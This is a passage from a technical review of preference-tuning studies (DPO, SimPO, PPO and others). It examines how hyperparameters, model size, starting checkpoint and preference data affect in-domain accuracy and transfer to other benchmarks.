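None of these four studies shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions. Option order deserves a separate test because it can act as a cue in preference pairs made from exam questions. If C is the correct option more often than chance, DPO can reduce its loss by making C more likely regardless of the question.

A simple test would rotate the options of each four-option question so that the correct one appears once in each position. A model that always chooses C would score 25% over the four versions, the same as expected from random guessing, but would get no question right in all four. The share of questions that a model gets right in every position can thus reveal a bias that average accuracy hides. Both figures are needed before and after preference tuning, since a pretrained model may already favour certain letters.

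Testing the models that Gopalan and colleagues tuned on MMLU-Pro pairs with the answer options reordered would help explain their 21-point in-domain gain. If the gain remained, the models would at least not have relied on the options' position. They could still have learned to recognise machine-written wrong options, which look the same in any position.

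## Sweeps over model size, algorithm and learning rate

Most of the experiments described so far used one learning rate and one beta for each algorithm, so a loss on a transfer test could be a general effect of preference tuning or a result of poorly chosen settings. A sweep, which repeats the training with many combinations of settings, can help to tell these apart. Three sweeps from 2026 cover models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and one of them gives both in-domain and transfer accuracy for the same tuned models.

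### DPO on five sizes of Qwen3

Mahadik, Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five were trained on the same SFT data (about 1.9 million examples) and the same preference data (258,622 pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO collection). The team trained every size with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶, where the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. They then added more settings, bringing the total to between 10 and 18 per size.

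The evaluation used eleven benchmarks. In four chat benchmarks, a judging model compares the tuned model's answers with other answers. These are Arena-Hard, MT-bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating calculated from wins and losses against a pool of other models. The seven static benchmarks, which do not include MMLU, have fixed correct answers or rules. They are ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, IFEval, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and GPQA-Diamond (198 very hard science questions).

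Chat quality depended heavily on the choice of settings. At 4B, the best setting raised the Elo rating by 176 points over the SFT model, which corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The worst setting was about 295 points below the best and so about 119 below the SFT model, which corresponds to winning only about a third of comparisons with the SFT model. A single DPO run with poorly chosen settings could therefore make DPO seem harmful to a model it would improve under other settings.

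The change from SFT on each static benchmark appears only in the paper's charts and released data, not in its tables. The tables mostly use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a setting's score lies above or below the average for all settings at that model size. The team averaged these z-scores over the chat benchmarks, the static benchmarks or all eleven. This puts the benchmarks on the same scale but hides the size of the differences. If HellaSwag varied by half a point between settings and GSM8K by ten points, both would count equally. A setting can also have a high z-score and still score below SFT, if the other settings lost more.

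### Whether benchmarks agree on the best settings

To compare benchmarks, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the settings on each one and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n settings without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a setting's two ranks. For example, if five settings rank A, B, C, D, E on one benchmark and B, A, C, E, D on another, four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

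Results on the chat benchmarks largely agreed, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size. For the static benchmarks, the average was −0.10 to 0.27, so the best setting for one was a poor guide to the best setting for another.

Low agreement could be noise. If the settings barely affect a benchmark, sampling error will determine their ranking. GPQA-Diamond is especially vulnerable to this because its score has a standard error of about three points. But low average agreement could also come from real conflicts, where a setting that helps one ability harms another.

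The spread of the correlations helps distinguish these explanations. For nine settings, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.35. When the team repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback as the preference data, the static correlations at 0.6B averaged 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is what noise would produce. At 14B, they averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.57. Some pairs of benchmarks must have agreed strongly and others disagreed strongly, which suggests real conflicts. Three Llama models that the team tuned on the Dolci data showed the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.62 at 1B, 0.57 at 3B and 0.66 at 8B.

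The agreement between chat benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judging models scored all four. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, for instance, every chat benchmark will favour settings that produce them. When the scoring was repeated with a second judge, the two judges' overall rankings correlated at 0.90 or more for models of 1.7B and larger but at −0.27 for the 0.6B model, so the best chat setting for the smallest model is very uncertain.

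### Different learning rates for chat and static benchmarks

The table gives the setting with the highest average z-score in each group.

| Qwen3 size | Chat: learning rate | Chat: beta | Static: learning rate | Static: beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
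| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |

At 4B, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks was five times the best rate for the chat benchmarks. At 8B and 14B, it was ten times as high. This is surprising if static benchmarks measure what the model might forget, because a lower learning rate should then have preserved those scores better.

This may be because the static group includes TruthfulQA and IFEval, which both rose substantially after DPO in several of the earlier before-and-after comparisons. A higher learning rate could raise these scores enough to hide a loss on GSM8K, so the static average is not a good measure of transfer losses.

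Several of these values are also at the edge of the tested range. At 4B and 8B, the best chat setting used the lowest learning rate tested, and at 8B and 14B, the best static setting used the highest, so the true optima could be further apart than the values in the table.

For the 3B and 8B Llama models, the best learning rate was higher on static benchmarks than on chat benchmarks. The reverse was true for the 1B Llama model and the smallest Qwen3 model.

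### In-domain fit and benchmark scores

Mahadik and colleagues measured how well each model fitted the preference data, but not its in-domain accuracy on questions with correct answers. They calculated the DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and recorded the share of training pairs that the model ranked correctly. The next table shows how each measure correlated with the average z-score over all eleven benchmarks. Positive numbers mean a better fit went with better benchmark scores. The comparisons are between learning rates at the same beta, because changing beta changes the loss even if the model stays the same.

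| Qwen3 size | Lower loss on held-out pairs | Higher accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The loss and accuracy measures give opposite results for the 0.6B model. They can differ because a few pairs that a model ranks wrongly by a wide margin add a lot to the loss, but each counts as only one error in the accuracy. One measure also uses held-out pairs and the other training pairs. Neither column shows consistently whether a better fit to the preferences helps or harms other scores, and most correlations use only three to five learning rates per beta.

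In an earlier set of runs with a different SFT loss, the team searched for the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preferences. Across these runs, lower held-out loss had an average correlation of 0.67 with higher static scores but only 0.16 with higher chat scores. At 4B and 14B, the run with the lowest held-out loss also had the best static average. A general trade-off between preference fit and static scores would produce the opposite pattern, but the mixture of benchmarks in the static average again makes the result hard to interpret.

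### Reusing settings at another size or with other data

Developers often save computing time by choosing settings on a small model and reusing them on a larger one. To test this practice, the team took the best of the nine shared settings at each size and measured its "regret" at the other sizes. Regret is 0 if the setting is also the best at the new size and 1 if it is the worst.

A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with beta 0.01 was the best setting at both 0.6B and 1.7B. At 4B it was almost the worst possible choice, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8B its regret was only 0.287. If larger models always needed a lower learning rate, this setting should have done worse at 8B than at 4B. The team trained each setting only once, so some of this irregularity could come from an unlucky run.

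Short trial runs on the target model were a better guide. The ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. At 4B, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end.

Changing the preference data mattered as much as changing model size. With UltraFeedback, the best shared setting from 1.7B upwards was a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.04, both the highest in the shared grid. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. UltraFeedback has fewer than a quarter as many pairs as the other dataset, so one pass through it gives fewer updates, and a higher learning rate might partly make up for that. The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of updates from the effect of the pairs' content.

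### A wider range of beta

The Qwen3 sweep tested only betas between 0.01 and 0.08. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a beta sweep on three models of about 7 billion parameters. As beta changed, Mistral-7B's abilities changed abruptly, LLaMA-2-7B's changed only in some areas, and Qwen-1.5-7B showed smooth trade-offs. *Capability Traps in DPO*, which appears to describe the same experiment, lists tests of arithmetic, simple logic, formatting and resistance to false statements.

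For LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with logic scores. The margin is the average gap between the DPO rewards of preferred and rejected answers. Developers often use it to judge whether training is working, but choosing the run with the largest margin would have favoured models with lower logic scores. However, the usual formula for the margin includes beta as a multiplier. If the study used that formula, a higher beta could have increased the margin directly while harming logic in some other way, and the correlation would not show that learning the preferences caused the harm.

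Training at a high beta also caused losses that remained after beta was lowered. This is unexpected, since a high beta is supposed to hold the model closer to the reference model. The losses may have occurred because, with a high beta, the updates soon come mostly from pairs the model ranks wrongly, some of which may be mislabelled.

Changing the loss can make the choice of settings matter less. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* compared how sensitive several algorithms were to their settings when the test data differed from the training data. It found that a length-normalised version of DPO gave more stable results than ordinary DPO. Gamayun's developers also used a length-normalised loss, which might partly explain why its benchmark scores changed little.

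### Eight algorithms at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares algorithms in a single software framework, oxRL, so that software differences would not affect the results. It covers about 240 training runs on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The main comparison includes SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of GRPO.

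The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and SFT used the correct solutions supplied with those problems. The GSM8K test set is therefore in-domain. The table shows the accuracy of the models' generated answers on it, in per cent. SGRPO is the most successful of the GRPO versions.

| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
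| Untuned | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | not run | not run |

SimPO was the worst of the five offline algorithms at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT was the best at 1.5B and 3B but added almost nothing at 7B. Li concludes that the ranking of algorithms reverses with model size and that results at 3B or below do not predict those at 7B.

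### How much of the reversal is formatting

The untuned 3B model scored much lower than the untuned 1.5B model because the scoring program could not find most of the 3B model's answers. The scores above come from a strict parser, but Li also reports scores from a lenient one. The next table compares the two for the original single runs at 3B.

| Size and parser | Untuned | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
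|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, strict | 10.69 | 18.04 | 16.45 | not run | not run | 6.90 |
| 3B, lenient | 62.93 | 44.28 | 42.91 | not run | not run | 40.56 |
| 7B, strict | 75.82 | 76.42 | 83.85 | 81.35 | 80.21 | 85.82 |
| 7B, lenient | not reported | 80.29 | 84.99 | 83.09 | 82.49 | 80.97 |

With the lenient parser, SimPO falls from first place to fourth at 7B, and its lead over SFT is less than a point, or about nine questions out of 1,319. Most of the reversal between SimPO and SFT therefore comes from how the models present their answers. Li also attributes it largely to formatting, and suggests that training without a reference model makes the format easier to learn.

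SimPO's lenient score at 7B is lower than its strict score. This can happen if the lenient parser takes the last number in the output and the model keeps writing after its answer. The lenient parser may then reject an answer that the strict one accepts.

At 3B, DPO raised the score by 6 points under the strict parser but lowered it by 20 under the lenient one. If the lenient score is closer to the model's real ability, tuning on GSM8K made the 3B model considerably worse at GSM8K. Alternatively, the tuned models may have written more text after their answers, which led the lenient parser to extract the wrong numbers. Checking the outputs would show which explanation is right.

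SimPO's settings may also have contributed to its poor results on small models. SimPO applies its margin after multiplying the log-probabilities by beta. With the beta of 0.1 and margin of 0.5 used here, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by 5, which makes its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. Hardly any pair could reach that, so nearly all pairs would keep contributing to the model's updates until training ended.

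The 7B runs used LoRA, while the others trained all the weights, so model size was not the only difference. Li checked the effect of LoRA by also training the 3B model with it, and got 18.04% for SFT, 16.00% for DPO and 6.90% for SimPO, close to the results from training all the weights. But formatting failures dominated the 3B scores and could easily have hidden an effect of LoRA on mathematical ability. The 7B models may also have seen much more data. The paper lists one training length for all sizes, but each run took 12 or 13 minutes at 3B and more than five hours at 7B on the same type of processor, a far larger gap than model size would suggest.

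### Accuracy outside the training domain

Li tested the GSM8K-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for transfer on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which requires resolving ambiguous pronouns. For each tuned model, the table gives the change from the untuned model, in percentage points, on an in-domain test and on the average of the three transfer tests.

| Algorithm | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, transfer | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, transfer |
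|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +23.2 | −0.22 | +0.6 | −0.11 |
| DPO | +17.9 | −0.06 | +8.0 | −0.21 |
| IPO | +21.1 | −0.04 | +5.5 | +0.16 |
| KTO | +20.0 | +0.14 | +4.4 | −0.22 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | −0.29 | +10.0 | −0.56 |
| SGRPO | +26.8 | +0.18 | not run | not run |

Eight of the eleven models gained in-domain accuracy and lost on the transfer average, which formally counts as a trade-off. However, no loss exceeds 0.6 points, and the unpaired standard error of a change in this average is nearly one point. The largest loss, SimPO's at 7B, comes from 12 more wrong answers on WinoGrande and nine more on ARC-Challenge, partly offset by a small gain on HellaSwag.

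At 1.5B parameters, DPO added about 18 points on GSM8K with a transfer loss of 0.06 points. This is some of the best evidence so far that a small model can gain a lot in-domain and lose almost nothing elsewhere. However, the transfer tests were far from the training domain and did not include MMLU. Some of the in-domain gain also probably came from better formatting, which a model can learn without much change to its weights.

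The training in Li's study also seems to have been very light. The listed settings imply three passes through 400 examples, eight at a time, or 150 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In the Qwen3 sweep, Mahadik and colleagues trained for about 2,000 updates of 128 pairs each, at mostly similar or higher learning rates. Li's models had also written the answers in their preference pairs, so training did not push them towards another model's style. Heavier training on less familiar answers could do more damage.

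For a test closer to GSM8K, Li ran five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. Their scores ranged only from 26.50% for DPO to 27.04% for SFT, although their GSM8K scores differed by up to 19 points. SimPO, the worst of the five on GSM8K, came second on MATH. Li reports no MATH score for the untuned model, so it's not clear whether tuning raised or lowered the scores.

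### Differences between training seeds

Li at first obtained identical results from different seeds. The framework had not passed the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so every run saw the same examples in the same order. After fixing this, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds each. The standard deviation on GSM8K was 0.2 points for IPO, about 0.6 for SFT, DPO and SGRPO, and 1.8 for KTO and SimPO. Two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

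The 7B scores predate the fix, so each is effectively a single run. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B could easily be chance, even with the strict parser. The transfer scores have no measure of variation between seeds either.

A larger comparison at 1.5B covered 20 versions of preference tuning with five seeds each. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, nearly four times that of the three-seed runs. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, followed by DPOP with 53.6%, but neither lead over DPO was statistically significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, averaging 38.2%.

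The data are too weak to support Li's conclusion that changes to the DPO loss are worth about one percentage point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points failed the corrected test because five seeds are too few to confirm a gain of that size when DPO varies so much. No version was clearly better, but real improvements of several points remain possible. Each version was also tested at only one setting, and the Qwen3 results show how much a ranking can depend on the setting.

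### Models with 70 to 410 million parameters

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) applied PPO to much smaller models. They used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million. They tuned each model separately on simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103), for 15 combinations. The preferred texts were genuine, and they made the rejected ones by cutting a text short, shuffling its sentences or attaching a continuation from another text.

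The table gives the estimated percentage of comparisons in which the reward model would prefer the PPO model's text to the SFT model's. The number in brackets is the SFT model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
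|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48.6 (51.4) | 45.7 (70.3) | 48.6 (115.1) |
| SmolLM2-135M | 53.0 (7.0) | 47.1 (18.8) | 50.3 (24.4) |
| Pythia-160M | 52.8 (13.5) | 45.6 (29.4) | 50.5 (53.5) |
| SmolLM2-360M | 59.7 (5.3) | 50.0 (12.7) | 56.5 (16.7) |
| Pythia-410M | 59.9 (6.5) | 45.9 (16.2) | 39.9 (25.4) |

Haque and colleagues argue that PPO's success at this scale depends on the SFT model's fluency and an informative reward, not on the number of parameters. As a rule of thumb, they recommend PPO only when perplexity is below 20. All five clear gains fall below that threshold, but so do three of the five news results, and none of those three improved. The type of text predicts the outcome about as well, since four of the five gains were on TinyStories.

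On TinyStories, the benefit of PPO grew fairly steadily with model size. On Wikipedia text, the largest model, Pythia-410M, had the worst result of all 15, with a statistically significant fall in reward. It also had the largest relative rise in perplexity on TinyStories, from 6.5 to 7.3, alongside its large gain in reward, which shows that a higher reward can come with a poorer fit to the text even in-domain.

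These results are all in-domain, and the reward model that guided the training also judged the outcome. The team did not run the tuned models on the other two kinds of text or on any test with correct answers, so the study can't show transfer losses. It also shows that a software fault can be mistaken for a finding about small models. In some versions of the training software, the LoRA weights were frozen without warning and the reward did not change. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic made training fail within the first few steps.

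### Whether the trade-off shrinks with size

Showing a steady decline would require measurements of in-domain gains and transfer losses at three or more sizes of one model family, which none of these studies has. Li's transfer tests cover only two sizes, and the results do not suggest a decline. For the five algorithms run at both sizes, the average transfer change was −0.09 points at 1.5B and −0.19 at 7B, while the average in-domain gain fell from 17.9 points to 5.7. By these averages, the larger model lost more on the transfer tests for each point it gained in-domain, but both losses are well within the noise.

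Mahadik and colleagues tested five sizes of one model family, but not for in-domain accuracy. The effects of size were often irregular. The best learning rate across all benchmarks rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell, and the rankings of settings at the two smallest sizes were negatively correlated with those at 4B and above. The MMLU-Pro results from Gopalan and colleagues also fit poorly with a smooth trend, since they show no clear effect of size.

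The earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that RLHF harmed small models but not large ones could still hold across the wider range of sizes they studied. Among small models, sizes are difficult to compare because a fixed learning rate can be too low for one and too high for another, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of the learning rate. A fairer test would choose the rate for each size by in-domain accuracy, then compare transfer losses between models with similar in-domain gains.

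## Comparisons of starting model, adapter and preference data

Several of the size comparisons above were hard to interpret because the learning rate or the adapter changed along with the size. Other experiments keep the size fixed and vary the starting checkpoint, the preference data or the adapter. Few change only one thing, and few measure in-domain accuracy. But they help explain why similar tuning gave such different results in the earlier before-and-after comparisons.

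### Mistral-7B with and without SFT

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tuned Mistral-7B on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting either from the pretrained model or from the same model after SFT on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 chat examples generated by GPT-3.5. They used DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation, which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss). Every run updated all the weights and made one pass through the pairs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so runs of the same algorithm differ only in their starting checkpoint.

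The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the 13 benchmarks.

| Algorithm | MMLU, after SFT | MMLU, no SFT | GSM8K, after SFT | GSM8K, no SFT | TruthfulQA, after SFT | TruthfulQA, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.92 | – | 26.76 | – | 43.73 | – |
| DPO | 59.88 | 63.14 | 30.62 | 36.01 | 44.78 | 51.20 |
| IPO | 59.87 | 62.44 | 31.31 | 19.86 | 41.37 | 52.28 |
| KTO | 59.53 | 62.31 | 34.72 | 42.15 | 45.90 | 52.98 |
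| CPO | 59.14 | 62.61 | 27.89 | 34.19 | 45.10 | 50.04 |

After SFT, all four algorithms lowered the MMLU score, by between 1.0 points (DPO) and 1.8 (CPO), or roughly two to three unpaired standard errors. All four also raised the GSM8K score, which is surprising because Pang and colleagues and Liu, Yu and colleagues both found that DPO on UltraFeedback lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by seven or eight points. But their SFT models scored about 38% before DPO, compared with 27% here, so the teams probably prompted the model or read its answers differently. All three papers found a drop in MMLU.

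Models that skipped SFT scored 2.6 to 3.5 points higher on MMLU than models that had it. Saeidi and colleagues report no score for the untuned pretrained model, so it isn't clear whether preference tuning raised or lowered that model's MMLU score. SFT itself may have lowered scores by a few points, which would explain the gap. The models that skipped SFT also had much less training in total.

On MT-bench, which measures chat quality, the DPO and IPO models trained without SFT scored below the SFT model, while the KTO and CPO models trained without it scored about the same as the SFT model. DPO without SFT had the best MMLU score in the table but was one of the worst chat models, even though UltraFeedback is meant to train chat, so a developer who chose between these checkpoints by MMLU alone would pick a model that had largely failed to learn its task.

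### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

The third starting point, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, is a later version as well as instruction-tuned, so comparing it with the other two isn't a controlled comparison. Saeidi and colleagues compared preference tuning of this model with SFT on UltraChat. The four preference-tuned models scored between 64% and 68% on TruthfulQA, and the SFT model scored 49%. They conclude that using an instruction-tuned model improves truthfulness, but they give no score for Mistral-7B-Instruct before further training. It may already have scored well above 60%, in which case preference tuning changed little and SFT on UltraChat lowered the score.

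On MMLU, all four preference-tuned models were within 0.7 points of the SFT model. DPO scored 4.1 points lower than the SFT model on GSM8K, a little over two standard errors. CPO scored 8.8 points lower on ARC, which is more than four standard errors if this is the 1,172-question ARC-Challenge set. CPO also lost 5.9 points on ARC when it started from the UltraChat model, but it scored about the same as the SFT model when it started from the pretrained model. An algorithm's effect on accuracy can evidently depend on the starting checkpoint, even at the same settings.

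*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) gives a more extreme example. The team tuned Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct on preferences for helpful or harmless answers, with the same DPO settings and five random seeds. The preferences came from BeaverTails, which contains questions with safety labels and preferences for the answers. The team trained only low-rank adapters, using either LoRA or QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to save memory. A separate model scored the toxicity of the tuned models' continuations of 1,000 provocative prompts, where a higher score means less toxic text.

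| Starting model and DPO data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 59.0 | 39.5 | 1.26 |
| Harmless pairs | 59.0 | 40.2 | −3.70 |
| Helpful pairs | 59.4 | 41.8 | −9.38 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, untuned | 53.5 | 38.5 | 1.27 |
| Harmless pairs | 52.9 | 39.2 | 3.52 |
| Helpful pairs | 53.5 | 38.2 | 2.17 |

MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, are transfer tests here, and scores on both changed little. The toxicity test is close to what models learn from the harmless pairs, although its prompts come from another source. DPO improved the instruction-tuned model on that test but made the pretrained one far worse, even with pairs that favoured harmless answers. The team suggests that a model without instruction tuning can't accurately represent the reward behind the preferences. SFT on the harmless answers raised the pretrained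 model's score to 1.86, so the data alone did not cause the failure. But the SFT runs also used a higher rank and learning rate, so the loss function wasn't the only difference.

### When DPO and SFT are almost the same training

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that the starting checkpoint hardly mattered for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The model had to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. They tested the model in-domain on 40,430 held-out question pairs.

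SFT alone reached 89.87%, and DPO alone reached 89.46%. DPO reached 89.77% after three epochs (passes through the data) of SFT and 90.05% after nine. Adding DPO to the best SFT model gained 0.18 points, less than one unpaired standard error. Feng and Yang ran each version once and used the same questions to pick the best epoch and to report results, so they rightly treat the differences as descriptive.

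The similarity follows from the loss. With only two labels, let z be the log-odds that the model gives the correct one. The SFT loss is then −log σ(z). The DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, which makes it −log σ(βz). Both losses push z up on every example and differ only by the factor β. The paper likewise attributes DPO's success without SFT to the closeness of the two training signals. We can infer little from this result about open-ended answers, where a model can avoid the rejected answer and still not write the preferred one.

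### Pairs made from weak answers

Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for DPO depended on the preference dataset. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) held the prompts and starting model fixed and varied where the answers came from. They argue that the preferred answers need not be better than what the model can already write, only better than the rejected ones.

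DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, filtered to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raised that model's MMLU score from 62.9% to 64.0%, while SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 61.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU went from 71.8% to 72.0% after DPO and to 65.7% after SFT. Both methods used the same preferred answers, so poor text alone can't explain the 8B model's six-point loss, which came from training the model to imitate that text.

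The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint that the Tulu 3 developers tuned on examples but not yet on preferences. In the original Tulu 3 recipe, GPT-4o rates answers collected from large models. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took each preferred answer from one small model and each rejected answer from an even smaller one. The table gives the scores in per cent. PopQA tests factual recall, DROP tests reading with arithmetic, and the two HumanEval tests measure programming.

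| Benchmark | Before DPO | Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Original Tulu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| PopQA | 29.6 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 15.8 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
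| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| DROP | 61.2 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.2 | 63.4 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 63.0 |

These scores are hard to reconcile with a general alignment tax. MMLU rose with all four datasets, by up to 3.7 points, and GSM8K rose by up to 8.2 points. HumanEval is the only benchmark that fell every time. It has 164 problems, so its falls of 1.5 to 2.5 points are well within one standard error, and three of the four scores on HumanEval+ rose. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. There, the Qwen pairs raised MMLU from 61.4% to 62.9% and the average over all eleven benchmarks from 50.0% to 55.0%.

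Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is weak on average, but not in every subject. It scores 63.1% on MATH, about twice the score of the model it helped to train, so the 11-point gain on MATH could come partly from good worked solutions. The Llama pairs are a cleaner test because the model that wrote the preferred answers scored below the starting model on both MMLU (62.9%) and GSM8K (75.7%). The tuned model still gained 2.7 points on MMLU and 5.5 on GSM8K.

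None of the benchmarks consists of held-out questions from the preference data, so they are transfer tests. However, the preference prompts were diverse, and some may well resemble benchmark questions. Geng and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own pairs but scored the official Tulu 3 model for comparison, so the 0.4-point difference in their favour is not evidence that weak pairs are better.

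A smaller experiment by the same team measured in-domain behaviour. Before tuning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1 on held-out prompts, turning almost every word into a heading. SFT on the three-section answers resulted in 4.4 sections, and DPO on pairs where both answers had three sections resulted in 6.1. Training on the three-over-two pairs taught the model to add headings without stopping at three. Going beyond the preferred examples in this way is useful when the answers differ in correctness, but a problem when they differ in length or politeness.

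### The gap between the answers and the number of pairs

Geng and colleagues also made 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Average benchmark performance after DPO rose with the rating gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better preferred answers improved performance little once the model writing them was about as good as the model being tuned.

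Two datasets lowered the average. Both took preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is most harmful when both answers are better than the trained model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good answers. All 21 runs used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, but changing which models wrote the answers also changes the answers' length and style, so differences in quality may not be the only cause.

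The source of the pairs can also matter when the stated preference is the same. *Deep Dive* used HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data collected by Bai and colleagues, as an alternative to BeaverTails. Many of the "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF are refusals. DPO on these pairs considerably lowered scores on the helpfulness benchmarks, whereas DPO on the harmless pairs from BeaverTails, which contain more informative answers, did not.

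Evidence on the number of preference pairs is weaker. Saeidi and colleagues found that all their algorithms did best on MT-bench, a chat benchmark, with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and concluded that alignment after SFT doesn't need a large dataset. But they trained in batches of eight for one pass, so using fewer pairs also meant far less training, with 125 updates for 1,000 pairs and nearly 7,900 for the full set. MT-bench scores also vary between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points in Zhou and colleagues' DPO runs. Saeidi and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size only on MT-bench, so their experiment can't show whether a smaller dataset would have prevented the MMLU loss.

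In a second task, Feng and Yang had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets and scored the overlap with the originals. DPO raised the score by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65 pairs. Both gains were about as large as the variation between repeated samples from one model. DPO with 325 pairs did not raise the score. The 325-pair set had five rejected answers for each of the same 65 prompts, so it added no new poems.

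### A broader measure of forgetting

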